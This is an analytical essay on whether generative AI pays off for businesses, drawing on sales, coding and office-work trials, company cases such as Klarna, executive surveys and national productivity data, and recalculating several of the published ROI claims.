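*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven randomised experiments at a large cross-border online retailer. The retailer ran them between September 2023 and June 2024, so the models date from that period or earlier. Each experiment compared AI with what the company did before, which differed greatly between processes.

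| Process | Compared with | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions before a purchase | An automatic message that no help was available | Sales +16.3% |
| Interpreting searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation software | Sales +2.9% |
| Product descriptions | Human-written descriptions, often minimal or missing | Sales +2.1% |
| Marketing messages on phones | About 2,000 messages written by staff | No clear change in sales |
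| Titles of Google advertisements | Titles written by sellers | No clear change in sales |
| Contesting refund claims made through customers' banks | Three to five outsourced workers, mostly using templates | Success rate +15% |
| Live support in the customer's language | Filipino staff answering in English | Customer satisfaction +5.2% |

The last two results come from the company's own analysts, who did not report whether the results were statistically significant. Contesting refund claims is the closest of the seven to ordinary back-office work. The outsourced workers could prepare only a small fraction of cases carefully, so the AI agent was being compared with an understaffed process.

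The chatbot's 16.3% sales gain is the largest in the table, but nobody had been answering these questions before. In further experiments, the retailer found that the chatbot's service was about as good as that of human staff. Sales were 11.5% higher with a chatbot that handed difficult questions to people than with people alone, although the evidence for that difference is weaker. The same system can therefore appear to add 16% to sales or almost nothing, depending on whether the alternative is no service or human staff.

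The right comparison for the chatbot is probably no help at all. The chatbot brought in an extra 27 cents in sales per customer who asked a question, or about five cents in profit at a 20% margin. Even a worker who cost only $5 an hour would use that up in 40 seconds, so the retailer had good reason not to hire anyone for the job. An AI system can still earn a return if each conversation costs less than five cents, including upkeep.

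The same arithmetic is less favorable for the version with human backup, which raised sales by 25% over no help. If sales without help were similar in both experiments, the gain over the chatbot alone is about 15 cents in sales per customer, or three cents in profit, which would pay for very little staff time.

Fang and colleagues estimate that four of the systems together add about $5 a year in sales per customer, without subtracting the cost of building or running the systems. The experiments lasted from a day to two months, so customers might have made some of the extra purchases later anyway. Return rates did not rise, which makes it less likely that the AI led people to buy things they didn't want. Two of the five researchers consulted for the retailer during the project, and a third was an employee.

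### Teams, administrators and office assistants

Output is harder to count in most office work. Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, avoided this problem by having 2,234 people write advertisements for a think tank's annual report in an online experiment. They randomly paired each person with either another person or an AI agent, without telling them which. Each pair had 40 minutes in a shared workspace. The agent, which ran on the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, could write text, choose pictures and send messages there.

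People working with the agent produced 50% more advertisements per person. Independent raters judged the text better and the pictures slightly worse. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, those made with and without the agent did about equally well. The advertisements made with the agent were also more alike, which could matter to a company that wants to test many different ideas.

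Comparing output per person makes the agent look a little better than it is, because the output of a pair of people is divided between two workers. The figures imply that two people together made about 7.7 advertisements and one person with the agent made about 5.8, so a manager who needs as many as possible by the end of the day would get more by adding a second person than by adding the agent. Each participant earned $9, so pay came to $2.35 per advertisement for two people and $1.55 for one person with the agent. Including the agent's own cost, the second arrangement would be less expensive per advertisement only if the agent cost less than about $4.60 a session. Ju and Aral do not count that cost, and their software called the model every ten seconds, up to 240 times a session.

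The experiment had no one working alone, although a company would normally have one person write a short advertisement. Someone working alone spends no time discussing the wording with a stranger, and so might have written more than the 3.8 advertisements that each member of a human pair wrote. If so, the agent increased output by less than 50% compared with a person working alone.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested an agent built for one specialist job, managing the rules that decide who may log in to a company's systems. In the study, 162 administrators had to merge overlapping rules, find security gaps, plan the introduction of new rules and check which users each rule covered. Those with the agent were 48% more accurate than those without it, and took 43% less time at the same level of accuracy. The agent helped most with demanding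 tasks such as finding gaps against a security standard, though a conventional program could do some of that checking because the standard is written down in advance.

The gains from a general office assistant are smaller and more spread out. Microsoft ran an experiment with its Copilot assistant at 66 large companies between September 2023 and October 2024. In early results, workers who used it spent half an hour less a week reading e-mail and finished documents 12% faster than colleagues without it. Nearly 40% of those with access used it regularly over six months. Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) also reported on the experiment. Three of these four researchers worked for Microsoft at the time, although they had full control over the results.

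Saving half an hour a week at $40 an hour is worth about $87 a month. If only the 40% who use the assistant regularly save that time, the average over everyone with access is $35, barely more than the $30 monthly fee in the earlier example. The firm could get a much better return by giving seats only to people who use them, but it would still have to find a use for time saved a few minutes at a time.

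Bojinov's trial could show whether agents built with local knowledge do better than such a general assistant. The company planned to run it over ten days in February 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Volunteers from a workforce of about 7,000 do assigned tasks after a training session, so even a clear result would not show how much the agents help less willing colleagues with their everyday work.

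### Companies that replaced support staff

Companies seem to get most of the savings by hiring fewer people. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use its Claude models reported few layoffs but less hiring. The companies often got the most value by reorganising jobs around the AI. They are Anthropic's customers, so they may be more successful with AI than most companies.

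When companies announce cuts to support jobs, their own figures sometimes don't justify the cuts. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. In August, the bank apologised and reversed the decision, admitting that the jobs were not redundant.

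The bank could have found the problem with a short calculation. If a call takes six minutes, 2,000 calls take 200 hours, which is about a week's work for six people. The calls would have kept 45 people busy only if each had lasted more than 40 minutes. The bank used its existing staff as the comparison, but the estimate of what they did seems to have been wrong, or the number of calls changed for other reasons.

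Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had a stronger case for automation and reversed only part of its decision. In February 2024, it said an assistant built on OpenAI's models had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time staff. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year. Outside contractors did much of this work, so a large part of the saving was probably an actual reduction in spending.

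In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. It started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a person, while the assistant kept answering routine questions. Klarna has not published a trial or a full account of its costs, so outsiders can't calculate the return. It made its $40 million forecast in the assistant's first month, before it decided to recruit people again. The forecast comes to about $57,000 for each full-time job replaced, which is high for outsourced support work, so it may include other benefits or have been too optimistic.

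## Results from software development

Programmers leave a much fuller record of their work than most office staff do. A programmer saves changes to the code as a commit, then asks colleagues to review a group of commits, called a pull request. Approved changes go into the project, whose developers later publish them in a new version, called a release. GitHub records who did each of these things and when. Many AI tools also leave traces, such as a settings file for Claude Code or a standard prefix on work by OpenAI's Codex. Researchers can therefore follow a gain from one stage to the next, which would take months of observation in an accounts department.

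### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers and three generations of AI tools, using these records and confidential Microsoft data on who used GitHub's own AI tools. Autocomplete, which they studied in 2022, suggests code as the programmer types. Supervised agents, from 2025, edit files and run tests while the programmer watches. Autonomous agents, also from 2025, take on a whole task and submit a pull request.

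The researchers ran a matched event study, using the matched comparison described in the section on testing and following each pair from 11 weeks before adoption to 30 weeks after. The table shows the gains in weeks 21 to 30, after the first burst of experimenting had passed. The last column counts only work written by the agent, as a percentage of what the developer produced before adoption.

| | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents |
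|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

The study's main results come from adding across the rows. Commits rise by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% with supervised agents as well, and 180% with all three, while releases rise by only about 30%. These totals assume that the gains from each tool add up. Nobody in the study went from no AI to all three tools, since the autocomplete users date from 2022 and the agent users from 2025.

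These figures also average each developer's percentage gain, which is different from the gain in a firm's total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Here the average overstates the rise in total output because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% from supervised agents, while the most active quarter gained 62%. Weighting the four quarters by their earlier output gives a rise in total commits of about 70%, rather than 109%.

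The release figures cover a smaller group, because the researchers could include only developers who had published something in the 11 weeks before adoption, about 12% of those who adopted agents. People who publish are probably more active than average, so part of the drop from 109% to 20% may come from comparing different people. This can't explain the whole drop, because Demirer and colleagues found that the gains shrank from stage to stage among both active and less active developers.

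### Why the gain shrinks

Their explanation is that people still have to review, combine and publish what the AI helps to write. The section on valuing time uses the same reasoning about bottlenecks, but here the researchers estimated how limiting the bottleneck is.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from one stage and human work at the next. This elasticity measures how well more of one thing can make up for a shortage of another. It is very high for two brands of petrol and close to zero for cars and tyres, because extra tyres are no use without a car to put them on. At 0.25, extra code is not much use unless people also spend more time on it.

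In their model, if the output of one stage grows by a factor A and the human work at the next stage stays the same, then at the next stage:

New output ÷ old output = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the estimated weight of the earlier stage's output, and the −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If the amount of code doubles, output at the next stage rises by 43%. As the amount of code grows without limit, A⁻³ approaches zero and output at the next stage rises by at most 59%. After the remaining stages, that becomes a gain of about 9% in releases. In this model, a tool that only wrote code, even instantly, would therefore increase releases no more than the autocomplete of 2022.

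Agents help with the later stages of development as well as with writing code, for example by summarising changes for the reviewer or creating the pull request. If supervised agents had only sped up the writing of code, the model would predict gains in files, commits and pull requests about two-thirds smaller than those measured. The gap between commits and releases should narrow as agents take over more of the later stages.

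The model is only a rough guide. The researchers, who call it highly stylised, fitted its two numbers to five results for autocomplete and assumed both are the same at every stage. The gap may also exist because many teams publish on a schedule. A team that releases a new version every month will go on doing so even if each version contains far more. Pull requests grew by 65% and releases by 20%, so an average release may now contain over a third more changes. If those changes are useful, counting releases understates the gain.

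### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether anyone used the extra software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before agents became common, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level, to about 13,000 a month. The number of new apps on Google Play partly recovered after a long decline, and there was no acceleration on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

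Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Over 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which. Some of the extra apps probably did find users, because if the number of apps doubles while the share reaching ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number reaching ten ratings still rises by a third.

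The study leaves out internal company software, which is its most important limit for a firm that wants to automate its own work. A program that matches invoices to orders never appears in an app store, and its value doesn't depend on downloads. It has a user from the first day, so finding users isn't a bottleneck, but it may have to wait for a security check or access to the accounting system. The study therefore gives little idea of how much coding agents increase the amount of useful internal software.

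The study also covers only public projects. The researchers checked their method against GitHub's internal data for November 2025 and found that it identified 24% of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, but captured 73% of all users' activity with the agent. They could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

### METR's randomised trials

The best-known contrary evidence comes from METR. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes its first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the developers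 defined the tasks in advance, splitting work into smaller pieces could not make AI look more productive.

In METR's study, tasks took 19% longer when developers were allowed to use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they thought AI had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

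Screen recordings showed developers spending less time writing code and looking things up, and more time prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues think that the developers' long experience left little for the AI to add, and that the AI performed poorly on old projects that averaged more than a million lines of code and relied on much undocumented knowledge. Over-optimism about the AI probably contributed to the slowdown too, since the developers were free to ignore it and often used it anyway. Unfamiliarity with the tools seems a less likely cause, because developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as the others.

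With only 16 people, the size of the effect is uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. Lijo reanalysed the data with a method suited to small samples and got an interval that just includes zero. The estimate also depends on the choice of average, and the same data support both "19% slower" and "24% more hours". The second is closer to what an employer would pay for because it gives long tasks more weight.

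Unlike the first trial, the repeat in late 2025, which lost many of the keenest AI users, suggests that AI saved time. METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers who had been in the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Neither result is statistically significant, with intervals from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the recruits. METR thinks these figures are probably lower bounds on the time saved and that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its data are very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

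METR (2026) then surveyed 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected a gap, because people use AI for things that would otherwise not be worth doing. For example, a researcher might have it build an interactive dashboard that would take days by hand but adds little to the project.

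Even the lower figures are probably too high. Respondents recalled that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, but the trial under way at that time, with different people, found a slowdown. METR was able to examine the published work of two respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more, and concluded that both were exaggerating. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. In July, METR (2026) still found it hard to tell how much AI was speeding up AI research.

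### Why the results differ

Other studies of coding agents fall between these extremes. According to Demirer and colleagues, Sarkar's *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026) and Chen and colleagues' *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) found productivity gains of 35% to 40%.

The results can be compared by converting between time per task and output. Developers who take 19% longer per task finish 16% fewer tasks in the same hours, and those who take 18% less time finish 22% more. A 35% to 40% gain in output corresponds to 26% to 29% less time per task, which is well inside METR's interval for returning developers but outside its interval for new recruits. The two studies that Demirer and colleagues cite therefore conflict with METR's first trial and fit only one of the two results from its second.

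Better tools probably explain much of the change between METR's trials. The ten returning developers went from slower with AI to apparently faster within about a year, though they could keep tasks out of the second trial. In the GitHub data, the gain in commits also varied by product, from 43% for GitHub's supervised agent to 199% for Claude Code. Some of that difference may be due to who chose each product.

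The effect of AI also depends on the type of work. METR's first trial tested AI on large projects that the developers knew very well, where it had the least to offer. Becker and colleagues say that their results are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. A firm whose own staff maintain a 15-year-old order system is closer to METR's case than a firm that wants a new script.

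The biggest differences in results come from what researchers measure. Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents brought gains of 741% in lines of code but only 20% in releases. That gap is far larger than any difference between tools or groups of developers in their study. They also counted output rather than hours, so a developer who enjoys using an agent and works with it all weekend appears more productive. METR measured the time spent on tasks chosen in advance, which is closer to measuring labour savings but misses useful work that nobody would have attempted without AI.

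### What AI laboratories report about their own work

The largest figures come from the companies that make the models. Anthropic stated in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review code instead of writing it line by line.

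OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the figure for top researchers at $23,000.

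These companies have the newest models and staff who know them well, so their results may show what other firms could do in a year or two. They also sell the models, and they have good reason to use plenty of computing power, which they get below list price.

### Why code and completed tasks are not a return

Code has no value until somebody uses it, and until then it still has to be reviewed and maintained. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more lines per hour of expected work, although they took longer to finish. A company that measured lines would have recorded a large gain even though the tool was costing it money. Anthropic's 45-fold increase might reflect a lot of valuable work, but among the GitHub developers, a 17-fold increase in lines accompanied a 1.3-fold increase in releases.

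Epoch AI, a research group, used language models to estimate how long code written with AI would have taken by hand. It points out that these estimates give an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. Suppose a dashboard would take 20 hours by hand and takes two with an agent. The apparent saving is 18 hours, but if the manager would have given up at most three hours of a programmer's time to have the dashboard, the gain is one hour.

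Completed tasks are a better measure, but the return also depends on what the failures cost. Suppose a task takes a programmer three hours at $60 an hour, or $180. An agent's attempt costs $20, checking it takes the programmer half an hour ($30), and the programmer does the whole task by hand if the agent fails. If the agent completes 46% of tasks, the average cost is $20 + $30 + 54% × $180, or about $147, a saving of $33. At 79%, the saving would be $92. At 25%, the firm would lose $5 per task.

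This assumes that the programmer notices every failure. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) compared an agent with a chatbot. The agent removed nearly all the failures in which a statistical program did not run or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and gave a wrong answer. The paper also reports costs, which few coding studies do. Agent runs cost 3.4 times as much as chatbot runs, and each additional correct answer cost between $0.02 and $1.13, depending on the model. For a programmer paid $60 an hour, $1.13 covers only 68 seconds of work, so the cost of checking for wrong answers matters much more than the cost of running the agent.

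At OpenAI's median of $2,400 a day, the cost of the AI is no longer small. A programmer at $60 an hour costs $480 for an eight-hour day, so the AI would have to make that day's work worth six times as much to cover its list price. For a researcher who costs the company $1 million a year, or about $4,500 a working day, the AI would have to raise the value of the day's work by just over half to cover that price.

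None of these studies compares AI with hiring more programmers, but the release figures allow a rough comparison, assuming a team of ten who each cost $99,000 a year (1,650 hours at $60) and an eleventh who would raise releases by 10%. Autocomplete also raised releases by 10%, and at $30 a month for each person it would cost the team $3,600 a year. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, which would otherwise take two more programmers, at a total of $198,000 a year. If all ten used agents up to Uber's limit of $1,500 a month for one tool, the agents would cost $180,000 a year, only slightly less than hiring. At $300 a month for each person, they would cost $36,000, much less than hiring.

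## Results at company level and how to read survey figures

A software team that publishes 20% more releases raises its company's profit only if customers pay for them or the company needs fewer programmers. Most evidence on whether such gains affect companies' financial results comes from surveys of managers, and the answers depend heavily on the question. In one 2026 survey, AI seemed to be paying off for 76% of organisations by one measure and for 7% by another.

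### What McKinsey and KPMG asked

The McKinsey survey by Tinkoff and colleagues ran from 4 May to 8 June 2026 and had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries. Of those who used AI in their own work, 80% said it had improved their productivity. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), which is roughly its operating profit, and that share had hardly changed in a year. About 6% attributed at least 5% of EBIT to AI and described its value as significant. McKinsey calls this group high performers.

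The 80% and the 37% can both be right. Respondents ticked "improves my productivity" on a list without giving an amount. An employee who saves ten minutes a day could truthfully tick it and still cost the company as much as before.

Whether a company reaches the 5% threshold depends on its profit as well as on its use of AI. If AI saves two companies $500,000 a year each, the saving is 5% of EBIT for the one with EBIT of $10 million and 2.5% for the one with $20 million. Only the less profitable company could count as a high performer. Neither percentage is an ROI, because neither includes the initial outlay.

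McKinsey also asked about individual business functions. Among respondents whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% reported that it had lowered costs there. The share was 25% for knowledge management, the lowest of the 11 functions. Most of these savings were 10% or less. If a function accounts for 3% of a company's costs, cutting that by 10% lowers total costs by 0.3%, which a manager could easily miss in the company's profit.

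In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. In 2026, 39% expected cuts in the following year. A business case that relies on similar forecasts should probably allow for many of the cuts coming late or not at all.

KPMG asked the 2,145 senior leaders it surveyed two very different questions. In response to one, 76% agreed or strongly agreed that AI was delivering "meaningful business value", which KPMG takes to include productivity gains, cost savings, revenue growth and better decisions. A leader could agree without knowing what the AI had cost.

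The 7% comes from a question that asked leaders which of six phases best described their organisation's "AI journey". It is the share who chose the last phase, "established ROI". Another 22% chose the phase before it, "driving adoption", which means embedding AI across the organisation. A company whose invoice system had paid for itself could reasonably choose "driving adoption" if it was now introducing AI in other departments, so the 7% may leave out many companies that have earned a return on some projects.

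It may also include companies that have not, because KPMG describes the last phase as "meaningful business outcomes with tangible growth opportunity", which does not require the benefits to exceed the costs. PPC Land defines the term more strictly, as outcomes that demonstrably justify the investment, but the respondents were answering KPMG's question.

In KPMG's separate Global Tech Report, 24% of organisations reported ROI across multiple uses of AI, according to AI Spectrum India. A journalist or salesperson can therefore cite 76%, 24% or 7%, all from KPMG in the same year.

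KPMG also found that organisations that could see all their AI running costs were five times as likely to report established ROI (15% against 3%). Watching costs may well help, but organisations in the last phase have usually had more time to set up cost controls, so the controls may be a result of their progress. The same caution applies to KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q3 2026* (2026), in which 86% of organisations with established ROI had a formal system for managing AI, compared with 31% of those still experimenting.

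### How long a return takes

Deloitte's *AI ROI* surveyed 1,854 senior executives in Europe and the Middle East in August and September 2025. Most said that a typical AI project took two to four years to bring a satisfactory return, and only 6% reported payback in under a year. Only 15% of organisations using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) and 10% of those using AI agents reported that they had already seen significant returns.

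Some of these answers must be forecasts or refer to older kinds of AI. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than three years before the survey, so nobody could have waited four years for a return on a system built with it. A satisfactory return may also mean more than getting the money back. The invoice agent in the earlier example pays for itself in 20 months, but a firm that wanted an ROI of 50% would have to wait 30 months.

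Deloitte contrasts the two to four years with a normal payback period of seven to 12 months for technology investments. That benchmark comes from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which sells technology, and it seems short. Telefónica O2's conventional workflow system, for example, would have taken up to three years to pay back.

### A broader survey of executives

The McKinsey, KPMG and Deloitte surveys mostly reached people whose organisations already used AI. *Firm Data on AI*, by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, used representative surveys run by central banks and a university in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nearly 6,000 chief executives and senior finance managers answered between November 2025 and January 2026.

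*Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 69% of the firms surveyed used AI. However, 89% of executives said it had not affected labour productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. The summary gives the average productivity gain as 0.29%, while the executives expected 1.4% over the next three years.

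These are still opinions, but they come from people who see the accounts, and the organisations that surveyed them do not sell AI advice. The contrast with KPMG's 76% is also smaller than it looks, because KPMG left out small organisations and a leader who thinks AI has improved decisions can report "value" without having seen any change in productivity.

### Studies based on company and government records

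In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked workers' survey answers to official monthly records of pay and hours to check what the workers reported. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including office clerks, accountants, customer support staff and software developers. They used difference-in-differences to compare chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT appeared.

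Two years after ChatGPT's launch, researchers found that chatbots had no effect on earnings or recorded hours, with a margin of error that rules out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users. Employment and total wages changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at other workplaces.

Yet where employers encouraged use, provided a company chatbot and offered training, 19% of the workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks. Humlum and Vestergaard had no company revenue figures after 2022, so they could not tell what those tasks were worth.

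The result is also consistent with a positive return on a cheap tool. For a clerk who earns $45,000, 2% is $900 a year, while a chatbot seat at $30 a month costs $360 a year. A firm could more than double its money on the seat without the study detecting it. The records also end in December 2024, before most companies had AI agents that could take over whole cases.

*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (2026), a study of more than 12,000 European and American companies published by the Bank for International Settlements, estimates that adopting AI raised labour productivity in European firms by 4%, with no loss of jobs. Successful firms may be more likely to buy AI, so comparing adopters with non-adopters directly could mislead. The researchers instead predicted each European firm's adoption from that of similar American firms, which the European firm's own success could not have caused.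 The estimate could still be wrong if the kinds of firms that adopt AI in America were also doing better in Europe for other reasons.

The 4% is not a return either. The researchers attribute it to capital deepening, meaning that each worker had more equipment, software or other capital, which the firm has to pay for. Wages were also higher in firms that adopted AI. Medium and large firms gained most, so 4% is not a suitable estimate for a small firm's business case.

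*Mapping AI into Production*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes an experiment with 515 fast-growing startups. Researchers gave some of the startups information about how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI and earned 1.9 times as much revenue as the others. They also wanted 39.5% less outside investment, while their demand for labour did not change.

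The experiment tested advice about using AI and did not compare using AI with not using it. Some of the advice may have helped by making founders rethink how they worked. The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of startups, so the average probably overstates the typical startup's gain. An established company with an old accounting system would also find it harder to reorganise than a startup would.

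### What shows up in the national economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used a Federal Reserve model to estimate how much data centre construction has added to the American economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP). Furman assumes that 75% of this extra spending went on imports, which do not count towards GDP. The construction boom therefore raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices.

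This is the effect of spending on AI, much as building a factory employs people before the factory makes anything. It does not include any gain to the companies that use AI. Furman, an economist at Harvard, thinks AI is starting to raise productivity too, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Furman suggested in a July interview with the Chinese business news service Yicai that AI might have added half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019 (reported in Feng 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*). Productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that time, or about 14% altogether, so AI would account for roughly 1/28 of the growth.

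*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that companies began to benefit from AI in 2025, when productivity growth doubled. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that the recent improvement probably reflects causes older than generative AI. It notes that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. National figures cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in those years, so they are of little use for judging a particular project.

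### Why gains in tasks may not reach profits

The simplest explanation is that people still use AI for little of their work. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 American employees, who used AI for an average of 1.8 hours a week, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week. If AI doubled their output during that time, their total output would rise by 4.5%. If it helped as much as the assistant that raised support workers' output by 14%, the rise would be 0.6%. Once agents work unattended, the hours that people spend using AI no longer limit how much it can do.

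Bottlenecks reduce the gain further, as with the code that had to wait for review. The gain also shrinks because scattered minutes are hard to turn into lower spending. Some employees may use the time to work at a less hurried pace, which benefits them but does not appear in the accounts, and others may get part of the gain as higher pay.

Competition can pass the savings from AI on to customers. Suppose a company processes other firms' invoices at a cost of $3 each and charges $4. AI cuts its cost to $2, but its competitors buy the same system and the price falls to $3. The company still makes a profit of $1 per invoice. Without the system, it would now make nothing, so its return compared with not buying the system is $1 per invoice. A survey question about whether AI had raised profits would miss this return.

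The gains may also come later, in a pattern economists call a "J-curve". In a J-curve, productivity first dips while a firm pays for training, better data and new ways of working, then rises above its old level. Furman told Feng that some companies were in the dip because they had hired people to work out how to use AI, that most had barely started, and that perhaps 10% had already made large gains.

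The J-curve is plausible, but firms can use it to excuse any disappointing result, since a project that will never pay off looks much like one that will in the first year. A firm can guard against this by setting interim targets. If an agent was meant to complete 70% of queries after a year but completes only 50%, waiting longer is unlikely to help on its own.

### Five questions for a published return

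| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who paid? | The sponsor sells the system, or advice about it |
| Who was asked? | Only customers, enthusiasts or the people who approved the purchase |
| What counted as success? | "Value" without an amount, or a definition that changes between the text and the headline |
| What was the comparator? | None, or only the old way of working |
| Does the arithmetic close? | The costs, savings, ROI and payback period cannot all be right |

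A study can be right even if its sponsor stands to gain from the result, and readers can check it if it publishes its costs and savings. Readers can rarely check a survey this way. For example, PPC Land reports that in a survey by TransUnion, a credit-reporting company that also sells marketing data and software, 53% of senior American marketing leaders said they had meaningful ROI from AI.

TransUnion surveyed 100 people, so even if it chose them at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 63%. The respondents were marketing leaders judging spending in their own field, and each could decide what "meaningful" meant. The percentage doesn't compare AI with conventional marketing software, and it comes with no costs or savings that a buyer could check. The survey is reasonable evidence of how marketing leaders feel about AI, but a firm could not use it in a business case.

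### The claim that 95% of AI pilots fail

The best-known figure on AI returns comes from the summary of MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), which reports that 95% of organisations are "getting zero return" from generative AI. Challapally, Pease and colleagues, who wrote the report, called the findings preliminary. They reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences between January and June 2025.

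The 95% figure has at least three meanings. In the summary, it is a share of organisations. In a sentence quoted in RCPmag's *MIT Finds Only 1 in 20 AI Investments Translate into ROI* (2025), it is a share of pilots, of which 5% were "extracting millions in value" while most had no measurable effect on profit and loss. Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of pilots achieved rapid revenue growth, a measure that would exclude a system that only cut costs. Fortune also described a different sample, with 150 interviews and 350 employees.

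80,000 Hours points out that 60% of the organisations had investigated custom AI tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put a tool into successful use. One in four of the organisations that ran a pilot therefore succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was at most 75%, not 95%, and some of the pilots may still have been running.

The sample was also small. Five per cent of 153 leaders is about eight people, and 5% of 52 organisations is fewer than three. BigDATAwire adds that the report barely explains how it arrived at the 95%, and that it counts pilots without sustained profit gains as failures even if they brought other benefits, such as saving staff time.

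Project NANDA also had an interest in the subject, because it develops infrastructure for AI agents that can learn (Virtualization Review, 2025) and the report attributes the failures largely to tools that do not learn. The report still supports a more modest finding, that few organisations in a small sample had a custom AI tool in successful use by mid-2025. The agents available now are much better, so even that finding is probably out of date.

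### Recalculating a 340% return

*AINTMA* (Pasupuleti, Allala and colleagues, 2026) reports an ROI of 340% for an AI system that manages software tests. A large program can have thousands of tests, and the system orders them so that programmers find faults sooner. It also writes reports on the test results. The researchers built the system and evaluated it over 18 months at one company with about 500 engineers. They measured the old way of working for the first six months, introduced the system over the next six, and took most of their results from the last six.

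The paper gives an initial cost of $45,000, running costs of about $35,000 a year and "net savings" of $680,000 over 18 months. Running costs for the whole period would be $52,500, bringing the total cost to $97,500. The paper does not specify whether the $680,000 is before or after subtracting these costs, so the table shows the return both ways. Both calculations divide by total cost, because dividing by the initial outlay would give about 1,300% or 1,500%, even further from 340%.

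| Assumption | Total cost | Gain | Return on total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings are before costs | $97,500 | $582,500 | 597% |
| Savings are after costs | $97,500 | $680,000 | 697% |
| Savings are before costs, and two engineers spent a year building the system | $295,500 | $384,500 | 130% |

A 340% return would require a total cost of about $155,000 or $200,000, depending on what "net" means. The researchers may therefore have included costs that the paper does not list. The $45,000 covers infrastructure, deployment and training, with no mention of the work of building six AI agents. The last row adds a guess of two engineers at $99,000 each to show how much that omission could matter.

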